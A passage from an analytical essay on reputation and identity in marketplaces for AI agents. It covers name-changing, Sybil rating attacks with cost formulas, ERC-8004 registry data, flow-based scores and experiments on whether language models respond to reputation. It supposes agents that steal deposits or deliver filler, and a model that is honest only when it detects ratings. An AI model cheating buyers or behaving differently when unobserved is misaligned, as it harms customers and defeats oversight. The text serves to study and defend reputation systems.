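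A stake deters both the old owner and the new one from stealing, as long as whoever controls the account has to provide it. With a 30% stake and δ = 0.8, a thief would pay at most $20 for the account and an honest buyer up to $22. The retiring operator would net only $20 from stealing after losing its stake, less than it would get from honest work and a sale at a price near the honest buyer's limit. The marketplace would need to hold the old owner's stake until complaints about its last jobs had come in. Otherwise the operator could steal just before the sale and leave the buyer with the bad ratings.

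Selling an AI agent could be safer than selling a firm in one respect. In Tadelis's model, the seller's ability leaves with the seller. An AI operator can include the agent's model, instructions and stored memory in the sale, so the old ratings could still apply to the agent's work. Hardware attestation could confirm that the software was unchanged, but not that the new controller was honest.

### Firms that change their names

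*Names and Reputations* (McDevitt, 2011), a study of residential plumbing firms, provides clear evidence that businesses drop bad names. Compared with the average firm, one with complaints a standard deviation higher was about 2.3 times as likely to take a new name, an increase of 133.2%.

Firms with longer track records were less likely to change names or close. This matches the theoretical model in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013), in which young firms are more likely to leave than old ones. Clients in the model learn about firms from imperfect signals of their past work. Firms that do badly leave, and some come back under a new name. No active firm has a worse reputation than a new entrant.

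McDevitt also found that firms that had invested more in themselves, for instance through advertising, were more likely to rename than to close, presumably because they had more to lose by closing. An AI operator that has paid to develop its agent is in a similar position, since it can keep the software and discard only the account.

In a companion paper, *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2011), McDevitt reports that plumbing firms that use several names receive more complaints. Neither finding proves that a particular firm changed its name to deceive anyone, since bad management might cause both the complaints and a change of owners. In *Name Changes Cannot Hide Deceit of Two Home-Improvement Contractors* (2022), however, the Ohio Attorney General announced lawsuits against two contractors whom the state accused of renaming their companies to counter bad reviews and trick customers.

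The plumbing evidence concerns firms whose reputations had already suffered, so we can't infer from it how often the holder of an excellent reputation steals at the height of its success, the case *Tempting the Agent* describes. A plumber would find that difficult, because customers hand over one deposit at a time and a single firm can visit only so many houses. An AI agent can hold money for thousands of clients at once, so that money could grow much faster than the fees the agent would lose by disappearing.

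## How one operator with many names corrupts a reputation system

An agent normally earns an excellent reputation by doing a lot of good work. An operator with many accounts can skip the work and have the accounts praise each other, which is the Sybil attack mentioned earlier.

Suppose the translation agent that delivered filler has five honest ratings averaging 20 out of 100, and its operator adds twenty ratings of 100 from spare accounts that have each bought a translation. The average rises to

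(5 × 20 + 20 × 100) / 25 = 84.

The operator is paying itself, so the purchases cost it little more than the marketplace's fees. In general, raising the average of n ratings from m to τ takes

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100. To reach 90, the operator needs 35 of them, fifteen more than it has already given. It can also use the accounts against a competitor. Five ratings of zero would cut a rival's average from 80 to 40 if the rival had only five ratings so far.

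A long honest record slows the attack. With 500 honest ratings averaging 20, the operator would need 3,500 false ones to reach 90. But the record protects buyers only if the operator has to spend money or effort on false ratings.

### Why a marketplace can't count the operators behind its accounts

The marketplace could ignore the twenty reviews if it knew who had written them. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that computers which know each other only through messages have no practical way to tell whether each identity belongs to a different party, unless a central authority vouches for it. He assumed conditions that favour honest participants, in which messages always arrive and nobody can break the cryptography. Even then, cryptographic keys can't prove that two accounts have different owners.

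Without an authority, two accounts can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone. The marketplace might send every account a different mathematical puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute, and accept only the accounts that answer in time. An operator with one ordinary computer could answer for only one account, but an operator with a hundred times the computing power could answer for a hundred. All the accounts have to take the test in the same minute, because otherwise a single computer could solve the puzzles one after another and pass for any number of parties.

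Douceur also considers a test of storage, in which each account has to keep a large file and produce random excerpts from it on request. Repeated requests would eventually expose an operator that had used the same disk for several accounts. But honest members would have to keep most of their disks filled with test data throughout the test.

The marketplace could instead accept any new account that ten existing members vouch for. An operator with about eleven times the computing power of the weakest member can pass the puzzles under ten names, then use those ten accounts to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an operator with no more power than the weakest member can get extra accounts accepted if members test newcomers at different times. In a community of 1,000, it can introduce itself to each group of ten under a different name and get a hundred accounts accepted.

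These tests would therefore work only if all parties had nearly equal resources and everyone tested everyone else at once, which Douceur considered unrealistic in any large system. Near-equal resources seem even less realistic among AI operators, some of whom rent a little computing time while others own data centres. A marketplace for AI agents also can't test its members with puzzles that only humans can solve, because the honest members are programs too. It would have to give the puzzles to the operators instead.

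The problem arises mainly where agents meet through public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls these settings "open environments". The problem hardly arises inside a single company, which assigns every agent's name itself. Even in open environments, a system may depend on an authority without anyone planning it. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature, unrelated to storage, would have weakened the network's defences by letting computers vary their addresses.

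An authority could eliminate Sybil attacks if it gave each party exactly one certificate. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this, and that in practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person. These checks are slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

### Scores that depend on who is asking

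*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a marketplace that can't count operators cannot use a symmetric score to limit what they gain from extra accounts. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on which account is which. Ordinary averages are symmetric, and *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) explains that scores modelled on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, are too. These scores give more weight to recommendations from members who are themselves well recommended.

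An operator could tie for first place under a symmetric score like PageRank even if no honest reviewer recommended any of its accounts. It could create one fake account for every account in the market and have the fakes rate each other exactly as the real accounts do. The best-rated fake would then have the same pattern of ratings around it as the best-rated real account, so the score would have to be the same for both.

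An operator can imitate every agent that a buyer has dealt with, but this fails if the score is calculated outward from that buyer's own dealings, because the buyer has never dealt with the imitations. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows through a network resist manipulation through extra identifiers.

In a flow score, each link between two agents works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount that one trusts the other with. A candidate's score is the most that could flow from the asker to the candidate through all the pipes together. Suppose agent A has never dealt with agent D but knows two agents who have.

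| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A trusts B | 5 |
| A trusts C | 3 |
| B trusts D | 2 |
| C trusts D | 4 |

B trusts D with only 2, so no more than 2 can flow through B. A trusts C with only 3, so no more than 3 can flow through C. D's score is therefore 2 + 3 = 5.

Now D's operator creates 1,000 accounts that each trust D with 1,000. If D's score were an average, it would become almost perfect, but its flow score stays at 5 because A, B and C don't trust any of the new accounts, so no trust can flow through them to D. To raise its score, D has to win more trust from B, for example by doing good work for it, or from A directly. More trust from C wouldn't help, since A's trust in C already limits that route.

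D's operator can still use the extra accounts to borrow more. If D declares that it trusts each of them with 5, A will give each a score of 5 too. If A then lends 5 to anyone with that score, D's operator can borrow 5 under every name. To prevent this, A has to subtract what it has already risked on one account from the flow before it scores the next. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for each other.

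Personal scores also make it harder for a community to enforce its norms. An agent that cheats one buyer looks worse to everybody under a shared score. Under a flow score, the victim can withdraw its trust, but this affects the cheat's score only for askers whose routes to the cheat run through the victim.

### An open register of agents

ERC-8004, the standard for registering AI agents, has produced a large public record of what happens when anyone can open an account and rate others. Each agent's identity token points to a file that describes the agent and its services. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence. The standard also describes a Validation Registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

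The registers of identities and ratings have run on Ethereum since January 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since early February. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found no Validation Registry in operation by then.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
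|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
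| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents appear to work. On Ethereum, 53% had no file. The same description, of an automated trading agent, appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Even the figures of 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues checked whether a file declared a service, not whether the service worked.

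Ownership is also concentrated, with 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) holding 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum. This does not by itself indicate fraud, because a single wallet can register agents for thousands of others. On Base, for example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

The ratings are not comparable. Some reviewers on Ethereum scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, "review". Many on Base used the rating field to record revenue, with values up to 4,971. The contract accepts almost any number, so a single rating can move an average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single additional rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

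Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop that attack but not the slower one. Xiong and colleagues looked at ratings that seemed to use that scale and found that the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

The contract refuses ratings from an agent's registered owner or operator. But an operator can get around this by opening another wallet, and reviewers don't have to show they have ever used the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of these may still be honest, since a service that tests whether agents are online doesn't need to buy anything from them.

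At these prices, even a mirror copy of the whole market is affordable. Repeating all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330 in fees, plus the cost of registering the copied agents. But a typical agent earns so little that few people would plan an elaborate fraud around it. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the cost of one rating, but an attacker can't necessarily capture what an agent has earned.

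The standard warns that averages over all reviewers are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Buyers are meant to choose which reviewers to count, and other services are meant to work out which are reliable. A buyer with a good list of reviewers could avoid much of this problem, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to supply such lists did not exist yet.

### Following the first payment

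Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers with a common owner by tracing where each reviewer's wallet first got money. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers identified this first funder, then whoever had first funded that funder. They flagged reviewers whose money traced back to the same source, including reviewers on different chains. They left out smart contracts, which can send money to many unrelated people.

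This method can flag innocent reviewers, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues do not describe removing exchanges' wallets, and they give no error rate. The flagged percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of money, which may be well above the share who work for a single operator.

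The method can also miss real Sybils if an operator funds each wallet from a different exchange or sends the money through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets on Base that a single operator had funded through one contract, and they recognised the group by its behaviour. Each wallet gave a rating of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction, which seems unlikely for independent customers.

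A common owner also does not prove an intention to deceive. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if operators were promoting their own agents. The drop was largest, about 16 points, for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which buyers are most likely to hire. But the same removal raised the median agent's score by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Many flagged reviewers on those two chains may be automated services that rate agents in bulk rather than sellers praising themselves.

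On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Even if every rating was sincere, a buyer who took them for the opinions of 20 separate customers would trust them far too much.

### Repairs and their limits

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard, which they have not yet tested:

- Show which registered agents are live, and hide the rest from searches.
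- Give every label a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make ratings cost more as their influence grows, for example through a stake.
- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit the weight of each group.

The second change would stop the attack that relies on a rating of −155,000. Using the median is a more doubtful improvement. It resists a few extreme ratings, but an operator that controls most of the reviewers also controls the median. The translation agent with five honest ratings would need only six false ratings of 100 to raise its median to 100, while the same six would raise its average only to 64.

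Proof of payment gives limited protection because an operator can pay itself. At present nobody checks the proofs, and on Base 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. If the contract did check them, an operator would have to make real payments to its own agent, but it would lose only the fees.

Grouping reviewers by funder would work until operators changed how they fund their wallets. It would also make all the honest reviewers who use the same large exchange share one vote. A cost that rises with influence is harder to avoid, but honest reviewers usually gain nothing from rating, so they might be the first to stop.

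Even records of real, verified work can mislead if a marketplace uses them to judge skills they don't cover. Xia and Wang studied systems that choose an agent for each task and may borrow evidence from related skills when an agent has little history in the one required. An attacker can build a perfect record in an easy skill, then use it to win jobs in another skill it has never attempted. In one of their tests, the gap in competence between the chosen agents and the best available ones rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. A rule against borrowing evidence for agents with no direct record limited the damage, although an attacker could still get around it with some effort.

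### Ratings made from payments to other people

An operator gets its money back when it pays itself, but not when it pays somebody else. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a rating system on this difference. They did the work at Circle, the payments company that issues the digital dollar USDC. Most payments in the study were in USDC, and Circle would presumably benefit if such payments became a standard source of reputation, so an independent test of the results would be useful.

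Ramji and colleagues argue that voluntary ratings are too rare to rely on. (They report fewer than 4,000 ratings under ERC-8004, which is roughly right for Ethereum alone but far below the 155,300 that Xiong and colleagues counted on three chains.) Their system uses only records of payments made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service automatically. The data run from 23 March to 26 August 2026 and include 66 million payments by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent, and the total was $6.1 million.

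Anduin is a flow score in which the capacity of each link is the amount of money paid. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a data service. A second customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a translation agent that the buyer has never used. A third customer has paid each provider $1. The plain flow from the buyer to the translation agent is 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits it. In an amplified version, the buyer's $4 counts once for each customer that has paid both providers, which raises both the limit and the translation agent's score to 8.

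An operator can make its spare accounts pay its own worthless translation agent any amount and lose only the transaction fees. But those accounts count for this buyer only if they have also paid the data service, and the operator can't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a worthless agent's score can't exceed what its operator has spent at providers the buyer already uses, however many accounts it divides the spending between. The proof assumes that the operator doesn't own any of those providers.

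They then tested how well several methods predicted which new provider a buyer would pay next, and calculated what it would cost an attacker to put a worthless provider at the top of every buyer's list. The test used 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331 over the previous 90 days.

| Ranking method | Actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
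|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified flow predicts about as well as counting shared customers, but reaching first place costs an attacker 23 times as much, or 20% of what the buyers had spent.

For individual buyers, the protection can be much weaker. Reaching first place for the largest buyer costs only $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. An attacker that diverted a tenth of that buyer's spending to itself would recover the cost in about three weeks. Attackers may also lose less than these figures, because the money they spend at honest providers buys real services that they may be able to use.

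The 813 buyers are a small and unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers, only they paid an established provider for the first time in the following 30 days. Most buyers made no further payments in that period. The test also measures payment rather than satisfaction, so a seller that many people try once and regret could still score well. In the data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them.

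The assumption that the attacker owns none of the buyer's existing providers could be a more serious weakness. An operator could run a cheap and useful service, wait until buyers had paid for it, and then have its spare accounts pay for it too, with that money returning to the operator. If a buyer had spent $5 at the service, each spare account could add about $5 to a worthless agent's amplified score for a few cents in fees. The plain flow would cap the total gain at $5 because it never counts the buyer's money twice, but it is much worse at predicting what buyers want.

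Anduin also cannot help a buyer that has never paid anyone, because no flow can start from an empty history. New providers similarly stay unrated until a customer with the right connections tries them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list of providers. Somebody has to choose the providers on that list, so a buyer would still depend on the kind of central authority that Douceur thought open systems needed, at least for its first purchases.

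## Whether AI agents respond to reputation

Even a rating that nobody can forge or escape deters nothing if whatever chooses an agent's actions ignores it. When the translation agent loses customers, its operator loses income, but the running model decides whether the next buyer gets filler.

A future loss of standing could influence that decision in three ways:

- The model reasons about it during the job. It reads in its instructions or memory that buyers rate its work, and concludes that filler would cost it later orders.
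- The developer has trained the model to act as if its reputation mattered, so it does careful work without weighing the consequences each time.
- The operator notices that orders have fallen, and rewrites the instructions, switches to another model or closes the agent down.

An agent that reasons about its reputation can avoid even the first breach, but only if it knows about its ratings and has a goal that they affect. Training can work even if the agent has no memory and never sees a rating. An operator can respond to ratings regardless of how the model behaves, but only after some buyers have been harmed, and may find it cheaper to rename the agent than to change its behaviour.

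### Models that weigh their good name

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game in which they could give up points to benefit one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out a limit of that experiment, which is that each model played only with copies of itself. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that the game had a known end. In the last round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so a player who wants only points gives nothing. The same then holds for the round before it, and so on back to the start. Giving in such a game therefore can't show that a model understands its own interest in a good reputation.

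Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation pay. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step, and told every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with 1 added to every payoff
- a public goods game, in which three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally
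- a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets that price plus 2 and the higher seller gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

Under the "repetition" rule, the same players met in every round. Under "reputation", players met random partners and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version of the reputation rule also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved, which a player needs to know to tell punishment from cheating. The instructions for repetition and reputation included an 80% chance of another round. Under "contracts", players voted on payments that rewarded some actions and penalised others. Tewolde and colleagues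 ran each combination of game, rule and models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players obtained, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
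| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's acts only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Reputation helped a good deal in two games, a little in the public goods game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. The incentives were strong enough for reputation to have helped more. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting but would lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 1.95 if later partners shunned it for the three rounds in which they could see the defection.

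But an agent has a reason to cooperate only if it expects its partners to treat it better for doing so, and in this experiment they often didn't. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so they did punish a bad record. Yet they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The low scores don't prove that the models ignored their own reputations, since a model that weighed its reputation correctly might have concluded that a good one would gain it little.

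This result is worrying for a market where sellers can easily change names. If buyers trusted a blank record more than a good one, a seller with a good record would lose nothing by cheating and then changing names, and might even gain. But all the players in CoopEval started together, so blank records existed only in the first round. The models may have trusted those partners because nobody had cheated yet, and they might treat someone who joined later differently.

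In the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler reputation rule yielded 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, 41% when it was 80%, and 32% when it was 90%. With the fuller history, the figures were 47%, 36% and 41%. This conflicts with the theory of deterrence, under which a higher chance of another round should make a good reputation more valuable.

The scoring may explain some of this. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance of reaching them. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing is 70%, but no more than 13% when it is 90%. If agents start out trusting each other and then stop, the score will be higher at 70% even if they behave identically at 90%.

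### Gossip with a verdict attached

Reputation produced much more cooperation in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. In their main game, a donor can pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. In one condition, only the two agents know what the donor did. In the other, called ALIGN, the recipient also posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

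Suppose that agents stop giving to anyone who has once refused to give, and let δ be the weight on each following round. A donor who gives, and goes on giving, can expect

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²),

while one who refuses gets 0 from then on. Giving pays if δ is at least c/b. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 5, that is a δ of only 0.2, and the experiments mostly used 0.99. The recipient gains nothing by telling the truth about the donor, but it gains nothing by lying either.

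Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs in each condition, and told every agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. The table shows how often donors gave when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
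| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, gave nothing unless others would hear about it. The averages for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 hide large differences between runs. When the instructions fixed the number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the chat models went on giving. Giving also generally rose with δ, most clearly among the reasoning models. This is the best evidence here that a model can take a future loss of standing into account, because giving changed when the researchers changed how much there was to lose.

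Several differences might explain why reputation did so much better in ALIGN than in CoopEval. ALIGN's messages include a judgement, whereas CoopEval's players had to interpret a bare log of moves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply. ALIGN also seems to have used one model for all the ordinary agents in a run, so each dealt with partners that reasoned much as it did. CoopEval mixed its models, and GPT-4o sometimes picked moves at random.

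Instructions may also affect whether agents respond to reputation. ALIGN's instructions tell each agent that it is far-sighted, that the message about it is permanent, and that future partners may act on it. They also tell it to consider whether a different choice would raise its total payoff. CoopEval's instructions mention that future partners will see the agent's moves, but they prompt this reasoning much less. A deployed agent told only to translate a document might never think about ratings.

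ALIGN also held up fairly well against bad actors. As reports accumulated about an agent that always defected and never gossiped, the others gave it less. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than these two. But the two kept the same names, so the reports against them stayed useful.

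### Sorting without deterrence

Cooperation in a group can rise even if no cheat changes its behavior in response to its reputation. Suppose that seven of ten agents always cooperate and three always cheat. If they meet at random, only 47% of meetings are between two cooperators. If the seven learn to refuse to deal with the three, every deal they make is with another cooperator.

This makes it harder to interpret RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents introduced in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. The agent may then pass gossip to a third agent, and it decides whether to stay connected to the partner. Each agent also writes an assessment of its own standing, so RepuNet supplies information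 that an ordinary agent might lack.

Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game. In all three, cooperation collapsed without the system but lasted with it. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters that shut out the exploiters. Unlike people, the agents preferred to share good news about others. Zhu and colleagues add that the experiment included some agents set up to be altruistic, which may have helped the clusters form.

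The isolation of exploiters shows that agents use reputations to choose partners, which protects buyers whether or not sellers behave better as a result. Measuring deterrence separately would require comparing the same agent's behavior when others can and can't read its record, while keeping its partners' behavior the same.

### Training a concern for reputation

A developer could make reputation part of what a model learns to pursue. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) did this with small neural networks that learn by trial and error. These networks are not language models, so the results show only what this kind of training can do. In each round, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in three random groups of five, and each agent chose one move to play against the rest of its group. An observer's opinion of another agent rose if that agent cooperated and fell if it defected against the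 observer while the observer was cooperating. The agents then averaged their opinions with those of others.

Over ten training runs, agents that learned from game payoffs alone ended up defecting. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far the gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent already saw four others in every round.

But Wu and Silva also added each agent's own reputation, on a scale from −1 to 1, to its training reward. An agent that always defects earns 1 more per round than one that always cooperates, but defecting can lower its reputation by up to 2. The agents learned to value a good reputation because training rewarded it directly, even if their partners never treated them differently.

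Disposable names would weaken this incentive. Agents in Wu and Silva's study start with a reputation of 0. If an agent could return to 0 before every round by taking a new name, it would gain 1 by defecting and give up at most 1 in reputation reward, so it would have little or no reason to cooperate.

In a second game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if the agents pick an area bare. They can also zap one another out of play for a short time. With reputations, the average agent collected more than 110 apples by the end of training, compared with about 50 without. Agents that shared opinions with the whole group collected the most apples but divided them less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and could hardly recover. A penalty must be harsh enough to deter, but an agent that can't recover has little reason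 to improve and a strong reason to change its name if it can.

Ordinary training can also change how a language model behaves, even when nobody trains it with reputation in mind. In CoopEval's single games, where nobody would learn what a player had done, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train most models on earlier models' written reasoning. The instructions asked for as many points as possible, so the result isn't evidence that the newer models would cheat a customer they had been told to serve well. But it suggests that good conduct can disappear from one version to the next if it doesn't depend on a record.

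A developer would also have to decide whether to train a model to always be honest or to be honest in response to ratings. A model that is always honest hardly needs a reputation record, but one that learns to be honest when it is rated may cheat when it detects that no one is rating it.

### When the operator reacts

An operator that chooses models by their scores can respond to reputation even if no model does. CoopEval includes a simple simulation of this, which starts with an equal mix of the six models and lets those that score better gain users over 1,000 steps. When the same players met repeatedly, the population's share of the possible gain rose from 59% to 99%, as users left the models that did badly. In single games the share fell from 7% to 2%, because the models that cooperated lost their users.

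Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because it needs a score for each match-up of models, and partners keep changing under that rule. The outcome would presumably depend on whether agents keep their names. If newcomers pay high enough dues, an operator earns more by trading honestly under one name, as calculated earlier, so it would pick the honest model. If names were free and newcomers paid no dues, cheating would earn 2 per deal and honesty 1, so the operator would pick the cheating model.

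Real operators also have to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an agent sells about 100 translations a week, and bad ratings reduce its orders by 5%. Weekly sales will often rise or fall by 10 by chance, so the operator might need about four months of figures to see the drop clearly. A marketplace could shorten this delay by sending the operator the complaints.

An operator whose agent gets a bad reputation may repair the agent, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, or abandon the account. Experiments on people give some idea of which to expect, because operators are people and firms. Sellers who could erase their ratings did so most often just after their bad ratings had overtaken their good ones. So the operator may be both the party most likely to respond to a bad reputation and the one best able to escape it.

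### Imitation with nothing to lose

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who protect their reputations. One could object that a model told that its acts are permanently recorded merely imitates what a careful person would do. The model has no savings or career to lose, and the instance may end in a minute. On this view, the experiments show only that models can talk about reputation, and a community that relies on reputation depends on models continuing to imitate people who care about it.

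The natural reply is that deterrence requires only a reliable change in conduct. Someone buying a translation doesn't need the seller to dread a bad rating. If sellers deliver filler less often when a bad rating is a real prospect, the sanction has worked. People, too, can be honest out of habit without ever calculating how a bad reputation would harm them.

I think the reply succeeds, but it puts all the weight on "reliable".

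An AI agent that imitates human behavior reacts to how a rating is described, which may not match how much the rating matters. It might protect a worthless rating because the instructions call it permanent, and neglect a valuable one that appears as an unexplained number. It might also imitate swindlers, since human writing contains many examples of them.

The experiments support both sides. ALIGN's reasoning models mostly stopped giving when the game had a fixed end, even though the gossip continued, so gossip alone was not enough to keep them cooperating. They may have been recalling textbook results about such games, but their behavior still changed with the incentives. But several models cooperated much less when unexplained digits replaced the gossip. Tewolde and colleagues also saw GPT-4o work out that one move was always better and then choose partly at random to "stay unpredictable",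 which sounds strategic but had no benefit.

The models' stated reasons don't resemble those of a person protecting a reputation. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the explanations, self-interest was the most common reason for cooperating, and almost no explanation mentioned conforming to a social norm. Under the reputation rules, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choices, and a model could be imitating game theory textbooks rather than people who care about their reputation.

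If a model does respond mainly to the words in its prompt, the operator controls how far reputation can deter it. The operator can encourage honest work by telling the agent that its ratings matter, but an operator that doesn't want honest work can leave the ratings out of the prompt.

### A test with disposable names

All four experiments attached each agent's record to a fixed identity.

| Experiment | How others recognised an agent | Could agents leave? |
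|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | A fixed number, such as "Agent #10" | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | A given name and a permanent public log | No, but buyers in one game could refuse a purchase |
| Ren and colleagues | A fixed ID and name | They could cut ties with a partner |
| Wu and Silva | A fixed place in the group | No |

None of these designs lets an agent take a new name or copy itself. They test whether agents respond to a reputation they can't escape, but not how agents would behave in a market where they could escape it.

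An experiment on that question could repeat Wibral's study with language models as the sellers, in markets where names are permanent, where sellers can change their names for free, or where there are no ratings. The markets without ratings would show how honest the models are when they have no reputation to lose.

Experimenters could then vary the price of a new name to test whether sellers weigh the consequences. Suppose cheating gains 1, and the buyers are scripted to avoid known cheats and to trust newcomers as much as established sellers. By the formula given earlier, cheating and then renaming is profitable if a new name costs 0.5 but not if it costs 1.5. A seller that weighs its future should behave differently at those two prices, while one that merely reacts to talk of reputation would probably behave much the same at both.

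A second comparison could more directly separate the effect of the wording of the instructions from the effect of having a reputation at stake. Every seller would get the same instructions, except for a true statement that none, half or all of the buyers will see its ratings. If sellers cheat less as that share rises, the ratings deter cheating. If they cheat just as little when no buyer will see the ratings, something other than the ratings keeps them honest.

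Experimenters should let some sellers keep their memory when they change names and erase it for others, because real operators can do either. To study training, a developer could train a model in markets with permanent names and then test it in markets where sellers can change names freely. To study operators, experimenters could put a person in charge of each agent, show them its weekly sales, and let them edit its instructions, switch models, add copies or open a new account.

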